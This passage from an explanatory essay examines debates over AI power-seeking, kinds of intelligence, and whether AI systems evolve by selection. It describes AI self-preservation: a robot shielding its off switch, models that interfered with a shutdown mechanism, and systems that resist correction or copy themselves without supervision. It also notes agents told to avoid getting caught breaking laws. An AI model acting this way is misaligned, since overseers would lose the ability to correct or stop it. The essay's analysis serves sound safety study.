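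Zador questioned whether this was the best solution. A real robot is not all-powerful, and attacking people would be risky because they would retaliate. His objection amounts to adding q, the chance that an attack leads to the robot's failure, to the model. Attacking is then worth 1 − q, so it is the better choice only when q is smaller than p. For a household robot surrounded by people, q would be close to 1. This is a good reason to expect machines to behave well, but only while they are weak.

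Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have many gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell was not reassured, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

LeCun's main answer was that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. In the model, a designer could subtract a penalty d for harming a person. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − d, and the robot would not press it if d were larger than p. But the penalty covers only the act the designer thought of, so the force field is still worth 1. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective.

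LeCun did not think designers had to foresee everything. He said people correct one another through education and laws, and can correct a machine far more easily by changing its objective directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof that a capable company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both readings seem right, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. But Facebook's ranking software could not anticipate or prevent the correction. A system that could do both might have a reason to keep its old objective, because it would achieve less of that objective after the change. LeCun's remedy therefore works best for systems that are still easy to modify.

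Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can solve misalignment. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

### What the reply assumes

Russell's calculation is correct, but only for the robot he defined. It is easy to confuse the claim that power would be useful for most goals with the claim that capable agents will therefore pursue it. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, which takes this distinction from Gallow, argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals such agents are likely to have and how rational they are. Drexler likewise observes that Bostrom's thesis applies to systems that act on final goals, and that many people drop this condition and apply the thesis to anything sufficiently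 intelligent.

For a real machine to behave like the coffee robot, several things have to be true of it:

- It has a persistent goal. It must keep steering towards the same outcome over many steps.
- It has foresight. It must represent the fact that someone may stop it and that the outcome would then not happen.
- Interruption would spoil its plan. A robot that could finish the job tomorrow, or whose goal was "fetch coffee unless told to stop", would lose little or nothing by being switched off.
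- It can do something about the interruption at an acceptable cost, which is the condition that Zador's objection brings out.

Boudry wants developers to remove the third condition deliberately, by giving AI systems only goals that hold while the system is running and that remain subject to further instructions, perhaps with a clause that sets the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. In Russell's model such a clause would work, because resisting would be worth 0 and complying 1 − p. Outside the model, developers would also need to recognise every form of resistance, and training would have to produce a system that followed the clause. Turner, like Ngo, now warns against treating a reward as the system's goal. This warning weakens both a simple reading of Russell's robot and the case for Boudry's clause. A machine rewarded for fetching coffee may not end up pursuing coffee at all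 costs, and a machine that gets no reward for resisting shutdown may still resist it.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, and it makes short tasks fairly safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance in every hour that someone stops the machine. The chance of interruption is about 0.2% over a ten-minute errand, about 11% over a twelve-hour task, and nearly certain over a month of continuous work. The longer the task, the more a machine like Russell's would gain by preventing interruption, even if its goal were just as dull.

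Turner argued that the debaters should have been estimating how likely it is that seeking power would be a system's best policy, or that the system would learn to seek it, given what they believed about its goals. He later studied the first question mathematically. For example, if a machine could end up in any of four states, one of which is "switched off", and its goal is equally likely to favour each, then staying on is better for three goals out of four. A reader who wrote to Boudry at Human Progress cites Turner's theorem that, in Markov decision processes, most reward functions favour keeping options open. "Most" here counts all possible reward functions, and developers do not choose among these at random. The theorem therefore gives mathematical support to instrumental convergence but does not establish how often it will appear in products.

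### From chess programs to agents

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a different worry about control. They argued that farmers can breed cattle for milk without making them harder to manage, but developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which narrows the gap that lets people control them. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though this prevents it from winning.

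This is evidence against the idea that a will to survive simply appears once a system becomes clever enough. But a chess program lacks the foresight that Russell's argument requires. It considers only the board, and none of its moves could protect its power cable. Making the program a thousand times stronger at chess would not change that. Within the game, chess programs do show something like instrumental convergence. They guard the king and try to win pieces in almost every game, because nearly every route to checkmate depends on doing so.

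*Chess bots do not have goals* explains why training does not carry this behaviour beyond the game. Many different aims would lead to the same legal moves. Only a few of them would also amount to trying to win in the real world, and nothing in training favours those few. Any part of the network that modelled the outside world would waste computing power. The reply is that people fear general systems, not chess programs, and developers will not train general systems on anything so narrow.

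For agents, the argument from wasted computing power may even support the opposite conclusion. An agent that maintains software needs to know about running processes, permissions, time limits and people who can cancel a job, so knowing about interruption is part of its work. Runs that end early also often earn no reward. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares (2023) makes a broader claim that he considers almost a tautology. AI systems of the time were poor at long projects and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting, and he thinks the two facts are connected. To complete a long project, a system has to keep returning to its aim when something gets in the way, and from the outside that looks much like wanting the result.

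Soares may be conflating two kinds of obstacle, software bugs and an owner's order to stop. People can train a system to work persistently around bugs and still stop at once when its owner tells it to. But agents do need that training and a chess program doesn't, so the chess program's good behaviour is weak evidence about agents.

Boudry's readers challenged him with an experiment in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. He answered that the models' behaviour varied with the wording of the instructions, and that he saw it as role-play rather than a stable drive. A later section, on what AI systems have already done, examines that reading. One reader replied that a model can lack a stable drive and still not be indifferent to shutdown. This seems correct, and it matches Russell's original point. His coffee robot has no general wish to live,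 and prevents an interruption only because it would stop the robot from delivering the coffee.

Boudry's best counterexample is an intelligent drone with orders to find a target and blow itself up. The drone has no instinct for self-preservation, but it has a reason to avoid being shot down on the way, so it also shows how a machine can protect itself for the sake of a task. Boudry adds that the drone would not care if its owner cancelled the mission. That depends on whether its makers succeeded in building it to accept cancellation.

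### What the lack of evolution leaves open

Zador and LeCun are right that an AI system inherits no desire for power from ancestors who fought for mates and territory, so the fact that clever animals like to dominate is little reason to fear a machine. But a machine could still cause harm while pursuing an assigned task. LeCun told Russell that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He argued that nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to restrain them. Whether climate change is an existential threat is debatable, but the example shows that pursuing a limited objective can cause very large harms.

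Machines can also pick up drives without evolving them. Language models learn from vast amounts of writing by people who value their lives, compete for position and plan far ahead. Drexler accepts that a model can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. He also says self-preserving behaviour can come from training by trial and error, systems designed to maintain a goal, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on particular choices, and he finds this more hopeful than an inborn drive, since developers can make different choices. However, developers must notice the behaviour in time to do so.

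Boudry makes similar concessions. He calls current agents a "hot mess", too unpredictable to be given unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts. His case against fear is about a takeover. To seize control of the world against human resistance, he writes at Human Progress, a system would need long-term planning, instrumental reasoning, dispositions that stay stable across contexts, self-preservation and broad agency. He agrees that such a system would have genuine goals, and denies only that greater intelligence would bring these traits automatically. Companies may build some of them in deliberately. They are already trying to make agents plan further ahead and to give them wider powers to act, because such agents can do more of the work that customers pay for.

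## The case for difference: two kinds of intelligence with their own strengths

The argument from evolution offers little reassurance if companies deliberately give machines lasting goals. Another reassuring argument does not depend on machines' goals. Its supporters think there is no single human level of intelligence for machines to reach and then pass. They compare humans and machines to two species, meaning that each came about differently and so solves problems in its own way and is good at different things.

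### Kelly and the ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He thinks people who expect an AI takeover imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses much higher, and machines soon to be higher still.

Kelly compares ranking intelligence on a single scale to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish near the bottom and humans at the top. Every species alive today has three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Similarly, nobody has a measurement that could rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly sees every mind as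 a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory, each with its own strength, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

This alone does not rule out a machine that is better than people at every kind of thinking, so Kelly relies on trade-offs. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so he expects a mind that does everything to do each thing worse than a specialist would. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats the average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects AI to be "extra-human", a new way of thinking, much as propellers on a fixed wing were a new way of flying that nobody would rank on a scale of birds.

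The trade-off argument has two weaknesses. Trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed, and a developer with ten times the computing power may be able to improve many abilities at once. The argument also compares a general machine with specialised machines rather than with people. A general system that loses to the best chess program might still beat every human at chess, and it could also run the chess program. Kelly himself expects engineers to combine different kinds of machine thinking into larger "societies of mind", so the limits of any single machine are less reassuring.

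Some of Kelly's evidence is also out of date. In 2017 he found exponential growth only in the resources going into AI, not in its performance. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially. But they cover a narrow range of tasks, so they do not refute his view that nobody has a measure of intelligence as a whole.

### Three limits and the strengths they produced

Kelly says that minds vary but says less about why human minds have the strengths they do. Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, offers an explanation in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He describes the problems that a mind has to solve, works out what a good solution would look like, and uses that to explain how the mind works. He returned to the subject for general readers in a Guardian article, *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?* (May 2026),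 where he writes that people usually think of intelligence as being like height and imagine that something taller is about to overtake them.

Griffiths argues that all human problems come with three limits. People live for a short time, each has only one brain, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

People must learn from little data because their lives are short. Even a whole lifetime of learning is well under a million hours, and some lessons have to be learned much faster. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them. People can learn from so few examples because they have good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than data. Similarly, a newborn gazelle can run soon after birth because gazelles have evolved some of the abilities they would otherwise have to learn.

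Developers can usually give machines more data if someone pays for it. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human Go players, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years of nonstop speech to say that much. Engineers have often found it easier to add data than to design good biases, so they have had little reason to make machines learn as children do.

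People have only one brain each, so they have to save mental effort, which they do by breaking problems into parts. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Computers have found that it can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. Their method has intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and fits in a short booklet.

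The trade-off can be written as a simple rule, which researchers call rational metareasoning. A thinker should choose the way of thinking that maximises

expected value of the resulting action − cost of the thinking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rough plan is worth 8 points and an exhaustive search finds one worth 10, but we subtract 1 point for the effort of making the rough plan and 4 for the effort of the search. The rough plan is then better, by 7 to 6. If thinking took a tenth of the effort, the exhaustive search would be better, by 9.6 to 7.9. A machine that can compute with little effort can therefore do without the intermediate goals that make human plans easy to follow. This would explain why Go experts have found some AI systems' moves alien.

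The third limit, slow communication, led humans to develop language, teaching and culture. People can pass on what they know only by talking, writing or showing, so they have created schools, scientific journals and companies to combine the work of many brains. But a machine can copy what it has learned directly to another machine. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for a system that had already transferred its data to another copy of itself.

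This is a convincing account of why machines solve problems differently, but some of these human strengths are ways of working around a limit, and they may not be advantages over a machine that never had the limit. Someone with a poor memory may take excellent notes and still know less than someone who remembers everything. Quick learning is more likely to be a real advantage, because sometimes only a few examples exist. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, where data are scarce, and software that has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it.

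Even there, Griffiths's account allows machines to catch up. He describes human problems as a subset of the problems that machines might face, and he expects machines under human constraints to develop similar traits. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would have to learn quickly, think efficiently and choose carefully what to send. Engineers can also aim for such traits directly, as in metalearning, where they train a system on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one from little data. Today's agents already write plans and divide long jobs into steps, which fits his theory, since their computation costs money. Griffiths predicts that a "flavor" of intelligence will remain uniquely human, which is a more modest claim than saying people will stay ahead at any particular task.

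### Two odd mistakes with numbers

If a mind's circumstances shape how it works, a machine's errors should show traces of its training. Griffiths and colleagues have found such traces in language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next token in a text.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in a list. The models did better when the right answer was a common number. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites their finding that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the list had 30 letters and 17% when it had 29. Long lists are harder to count, but length was not the main cause. When GPT-4 counted characters, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how common the answer was and 0.76 with how large it was.

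The explanation is Bayesian, meaning that the model combines the evidence in front of it with what it expected beforehand. Suppose a list has 29 letters, and the model's impression of the list makes 29 twice as likely as 30. Suppose also that 30 is ten times as common in the text it learned from. The odds in favour of 30 are then

10 × 1/2 = 5 to 1,

which leaves 29 with a chance of one in six, or about 17%. If the list has 30 letters, the impression and the expectation both favour 30, the odds are 10 × 2 = 20 to 1, and the chance of a right answer is about 95%. These inputs are invented to resemble the measured results, but they show how a habit that helps in predicting text can ruin a simple count.

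Marjieh, Veselovsky, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, report a different mistake. They tested six models from 2024 on thousands of problems like this one: you need a compound at 785 parts per million, and you must choose between a test tube at 685 and another at 791. The second tube is closer, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit, so a model that treats numbers partly as strings of characters may choose the first.

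The share of wrong choices varied enormously:

| Model | Wrong with three-digit numbers | Wrong with five-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

All six models made some errors of this kind. In a separate task without test tubes, Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to rate how similar pairs of numbers were. A standard psychological measure of numerical distance accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the number of differing digits raised this to about 73%. The models apparently treated numbers partly as quantities and partly as strings of digits.

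Neither experiment included models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4o had already almost stopped choosing the wrong tube in 2024. Marjieh and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and thought reasoning might fundamentally change the results. An agent can also count letters by running a one-line program, which counts 29 letters as easily as 30. So the experiments are good evidence that training gives a machine odd quirks, but they provide little evidence about which quirks will last.

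### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most careful case against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all minds can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI starts out narrow, reaches the human level and goes on to superintelligence. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" often depend on the model, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity.

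Their first objection is to "human level" as a marker on the scale. People keep moving it. Once machines mastered chess, for example, the game stopped counting as a sign of great intelligence. The marker is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Someone could list every kind of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally reasonable weights would give a very different number. Finally, the marker favours whatever humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they have a tiny working memory and are slow at arithmetic.

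The deeper objection is that "general intelligence" may not be a single thing that can be measured on a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments, but the possibilities are countless and there is no neutral way to weigh them. Human intelligence is also less general than it seems, since almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

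Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet few people would say that this settles whether a machine has human-level intelligence. In humans, a good score at best correlates with some wider abilities, and that correlation need not hold in machines. This is a strong reason not to put people and machines on one scale, but a weaker reason not to compare machines with each other, because machines built with similar methods may well have abilities that rise together. Epoch AI's index, for instance, can be a useful summary of progress without measuring intelligence in general.

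Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with failures few humans would show, sometimes within the same field. "Strange" here means unlike human thinking, so an octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger still. GPT-5's uneven results on METR's two-hour tasks fit this description.

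Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that correctly identified the original will misidentify the new version. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Humans have blind spots too, and a machine that never fell for optical illusions would be wrong to conclude from them that people lack general intelligence.

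So neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can judge a system's overall ability from one result, whether it is a failure at a simple task or an impressive score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's critique of the linear model, expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture. But they also take up her warning that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, because it might become extremely capable without ever passing through a humanlike stage. Anyone who waits for machines to stop making silly mistakes before taking them seriously might therefore wait too long.

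### Mathematics as an example

Mathematics is a good place to see strange intelligence because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao write that the same AI that routinely makes basic errors can answer a complex problem more accurately than human experts, or supply a strange but valid proof. One of their examples of a basic error is the claim that all odd numbers are prime, a mistake human mathematicians learn to avoid early. They warn that new advances may make anything they say about the technology outdated.

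Klowden and Tao want people to use these differences. They think AI can extend what humans can do alone or together, and they want developers to build it around human needs and to value what human thought contributes. Human mathematicians, for instance, want a correct proof, but they also want to know why the result is true, which steps mattered most and where else the method might apply.

This is largely a recommendation about how to develop AI, so it does not show that humans and machines will remain complementary if developers choose otherwise. Klowden and Tao suggest that one can still test understanding by asking a proof's author to explain and defend it, but they allow that future systems may also pass.

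Klowden and Tao also identify a drawback of difference that reassuring accounts tend to omit. Experienced mathematicians often judge a proof by its "smell" before they check each step. This works on human proofs because people who lack good intuition usually reveal this in other ways. It works badly on AI proofs, which can look flawless and still contain a fundamental error, because developers train the models to produce text that resembles correct work. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a special language, can help, but Klowden and Tao estimate that translating an ordinary proof into such a language takes five to ten times as long as writing it did. Fields outside mathematics often have no such program, so the stranger a machine's mistakes are, the harder it is to supervise.

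### From difference to safety

The reassuring use of the species comparison often runs together three claims:

- Humans and machines have different kinds of intelligence.
- Neither will surpass the other at everything.
- Neither threatens the other.

There is good evidence that the two differ. Whether that is enough to rule out machines that surpass us can be tested with some invented scores out of ten:

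| | Recall | Learning from few examples | Formal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Later machine | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The human and the first machine cannot be ranked without deciding how much each ability matters. Let a, b and c be the weights of the three abilities, adding up to 1. The machine's lead over the human is then

2a − 2b + 2c = 2 − 4b.

The machine is ahead if learning from few examples gets less than half the weight, and the human is ahead if it gets more. The scores don't show which weights are right, as Kelly and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

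The later machine has improved at only one thing. It may still work in a completely different way from a person and make different mistakes. But its lead is now

2a + b + 2c = 2 − b,

which is at least 1 whatever the weights. It is different in kind and still better on every count. So intelligence can have many dimensions and "smarter than humans" can still mean something, contrary to what Kelly says, if one mind is ahead on all of them.

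Being ahead on every ability is much harder with a realistic number of them. If there were 100 separate abilities and a machine had a 99% chance of leading on each, independently of the others, its chance of leading on all of them would be only about 37%. Real abilities are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide. It supports the expectation that people will keep some advantages for a while, although being different from machines does not by itself guarantee any. A later section discusses which advantages people may keep and for how long.

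Some writers avoid this problem by basing the difference on something other than ability. According to Mint's *AI versus German philosophers*, the philosopher Rüdiger Safranski accepts that machines will outdo people in many, if not all, intellectual domains. He thinks people were wrong to believe that intelligence makes them special, and that spirit (*Geist*) sets them apart instead. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a language model cannot make commitments or answer for what it writes, so only people can be responsible for how they use its output. He thinks more capable models would not change this. Because these differences do not depend on ability, they could survive any amount of progress, but they also offer little protection. A machine that has no spirit and cannot be held responsible could still do a great deal of damage.

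Two parties can also endanger each other when neither surpasses the other at everything. Mosquitoes are worse than people at almost everything, yet they kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading disease. Anyone who concludes from their different strengths that humans and machines do not threaten each other must also assume that the two will not come into conflict, or that the strengths people keep would protect them. A machine could also surpass people at everything and be harmless, as Zador and LeCun expect of machines that simply serve human goals.

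### Doing the same work by other means

Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that humans have special abilities that machines could never match. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on their book's website, they argue that such abilities would be "not especially relevant" even if they existed, because a machine could do the same kind of work in another way. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a very different method from his to find winning moves. They think the important question is whether machines become able to predict and steer the world.

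If machines lack a human strength because they never had the limit that produced it, they may not need the strength either. Griffiths's own examples support this view. A computer with a lookup table does not understand the Rubik's cube as a person does, but it solves the cube in fewer than half as many moves. AlphaGo won at Go without human-style goals.

The reply is weaker outside games. Chess has exact rules and a fully visible board, so a computer can simulate millions of moves. Kelly points out that nobody, however intelligent, can cure cancer just by thinking about the existing scientific literature, because the missing facts have to come from experiments. He calls the belief that thinking alone would be enough "thinkism". Where experiments are slow or data are scarce, the ability to learn quickly from a few examples may be hard to replace. But the need for experiments slows both people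 and machines, so it favours people only if they learn more from each experiment than machines do.

A weakness in a machine therefore protects people only if a harmful task requires the missing ability and the machine has no other way to do it. A system that counts letters badly could still write a persuasive lie. A weakness can also cause harm. Choosing the wrong test tube in a real laboratory might lead to an accident, even if the model had no plan to hurt anyone.

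The invented scores also illustrate this point. Suppose a harmful task needs at least 8 for recall, 2 for learning from few examples and 7 for formal reasoning. The first machine can do it. People are better at learning from few examples, but the task needs too little of that ability for their advantage to matter. If the task needs 5 for learning, the first machine fails and the later one succeeds. The first machine could also succeed with a human accomplice who supplies the learning, so complementary strengths help people who want to do harm, just as they help mathematicians.

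## Whether AI systems evolve as living things do

Zador and LeCun found it reassuring that AI systems have no ancestors that fought to survive. That reassurance would not last if AI systems started to evolve, and some biologists and AI researchers think they soon will or already do. In this debate, those who compare AI systems to a species mean it almost literally. They claim that the systems form a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors.

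### Three conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated what a population needs for natural selection to act on it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his conditions, which come down to:

- Variation: individuals differ in their build and behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect this success.

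Nothing here refers to DNA or cells, so the conditions can also apply to languages, ideas or software.

AI systems clearly vary, since rival companies build different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. They also differ in success, because a popular model runs on more computers and attracts imitators. Heredity is less obvious because models do not have offspring, but engineers build each new model with data, code and methods from earlier ones. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, that the resulting resemblance between models is enough to count as heredity. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to support a more radical view, that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce.

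Meeting the conditions for natural selection is little evidence of danger, because it shows that selection is happening but not which traits it favours. Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet the conditions too. Chrome spread, its rivals imitated it, and Internet Explorer died out.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for the conditions, shows what else one needs to know. Let z be 1 for an AI system that resists correction and 0 for one that accepts it, and let w be the number of copies a system leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

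Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and is positive if resisters leave more copies. The other term covers changes between a system and its copies.

In an invented example, half the systems resist correction, and each resister leaves three copies while each of the others leaves one. The selection term is then +0.25, so the share of resisters rises from 50% to 75%. If developers retrain two-thirds of the resisters' copies to accept correction, the other term is −0.5, and the share falls to 25%. The share would also fall to 25% without retraining if people copied the systems that accept correction three times as often as the resisters. The dispute is about what these numbers will be for real AI systems and who will control them.

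### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If so, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Biologists call behaviour "selfish" when it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, and the term doesn't imply intention. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers readier to mate, so they leave more offspring than they would if they cared for every cub.

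Competition between companies would select which AI systems spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to perform better, and other companies will copy it. An AI built into a company's daily operations will also outlast one that is easy to turn off. After months without a visible mistake, managers will stop checking the agent's work in order to save money. Each step makes commercial sense, even though nobody involved wants a dangerous AI. Hendrycks adds that several generations of AI could pass in a few minutes, so selection could change the population very quickly.

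Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. The chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas today's models learn skills that their developers neither planned nor fully understand. Companies accepted this because such models perform better. That is a real loss of control, but a system can be opaque without being selfish. His definition of selfishness is also broad enough to cover an AI that merely takes over someone's job. Plenty of evidence shows selfishness in that sense, but it gives little support to the prediction that AI systems will deceive people and seize power.

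Hendrycks sees no useful difference between artificial and natural selection in AI. People choose which systems to build, which makes the selection artificial, but he argues that those who have to keep up with competitors mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive.

### Domestication and "Darwinian spaces"

Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich think this difference is crucial. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so aggression reduced a dog's chance of leaving descendants. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

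They make the difference precise with "Darwinian spaces", an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each axis of such a space represents a feature of an evolving population, and the population's position shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of Darwinian evolution. The axes include how faithfully individuals copy their traits to their offspring, how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck, and whether small changes in design usually lead to small changes in success. Rabbits would be close to the textbook case. Empires would be further away because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring.

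AI development is very different from the textbook case of evolution. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. They can also redesign a system from scratch, while organisms mostly change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight, meaning engineers' ability to predict some effects of a change and decide what to keep.

Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which versions to keep and copy. Systems that copied themselves without human supervision would have gone feral, like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of unsupervised copying could produce AI systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to kill, as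 some people breed fighting dogs.

Boudry and Friederich also don't think competition always makes products more dangerous. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers want safe flights and regulators insist on them. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Aviation is a good counterexample to any general law that competition erodes safety, but it depends on accidents being visible and on the responsible company paying for them, which may not be true of every harm from AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works.

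### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, warns that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution in their components, their learning rules and the conditions in which people use them. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The first corresponds to domestication and the second to going feral. The two sides agree about which situation is dangerous, but Müller and colleagues think it is much closer than the other side does.

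They also think AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level ability. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. If this is right, the weakness of early-stage AI does not guarantee safety, because the ability to make varying copies would matter more than general intelligence. However, the rabies virus is effective because it underwent selection inside animals for a very long time, and no AI system has had a similar history.

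Müller and colleagues expect AI to make up for its late start by evolving quickly. A program can pass on whatever it has learned, whereas puppies are not born knowing the tricks their parents learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria. A language model might similarly identify a function it needs to survive and find code for it.

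Boudry and Friederich use some of these same features to show that AI development is not very Darwinian. Borrowing and foresight do make it less Darwinian, but they also make change faster, so a process can be less Darwinian without being less dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept part of this point. They say an AI that redesigned itself would not be evolving blindly but could still "outcompete" humans in a loose sense.

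### Tierra

Tierra, a program from 1990, is the classic example of an ecosystem scenario inside a computer. *The Artificial Life Lesson*, an essay on forty years of digital evolution, describes how the biologist Thomas Ray built it. He made a simulated computer with about thirty instructions, chosen so that a program would usually still run after a random mutation. He then put in a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself into free memory. A scheduler gave each program turns on the processor, and a "reaper" deleted programs when memory filled up.

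Ray did not specify what the programs should become. Within hours, some were only 45 instructions long. Shorter programs have an advantage because they take less time to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a 45-instruction program makes 16 copies in the time that the original makes nine. Parasites also appeared, which had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Boudry lists other biological phenomena that arise in such systems, including deception, arms races and parasites that live on parasites.

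Tierra is strong evidence that selection can produce exploitation even when nobody designs it and no program understands anything. It is weaker evidence about AI systems on the internet, because Ray built a world in which copying was the only way to last and mutations were rarely fatal. Random changes usually break ordinary software. A language model that edits code with some understanding could avoid this problem, which is why Müller and colleagues focus so heavily on systems that rewrite themselves.

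### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

They started with one simple coding agent, made of a language model and a program that gave it tools. Each round of the process had four steps:

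1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but less so if they already have many offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts coding tasks, starting with ten simple checks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

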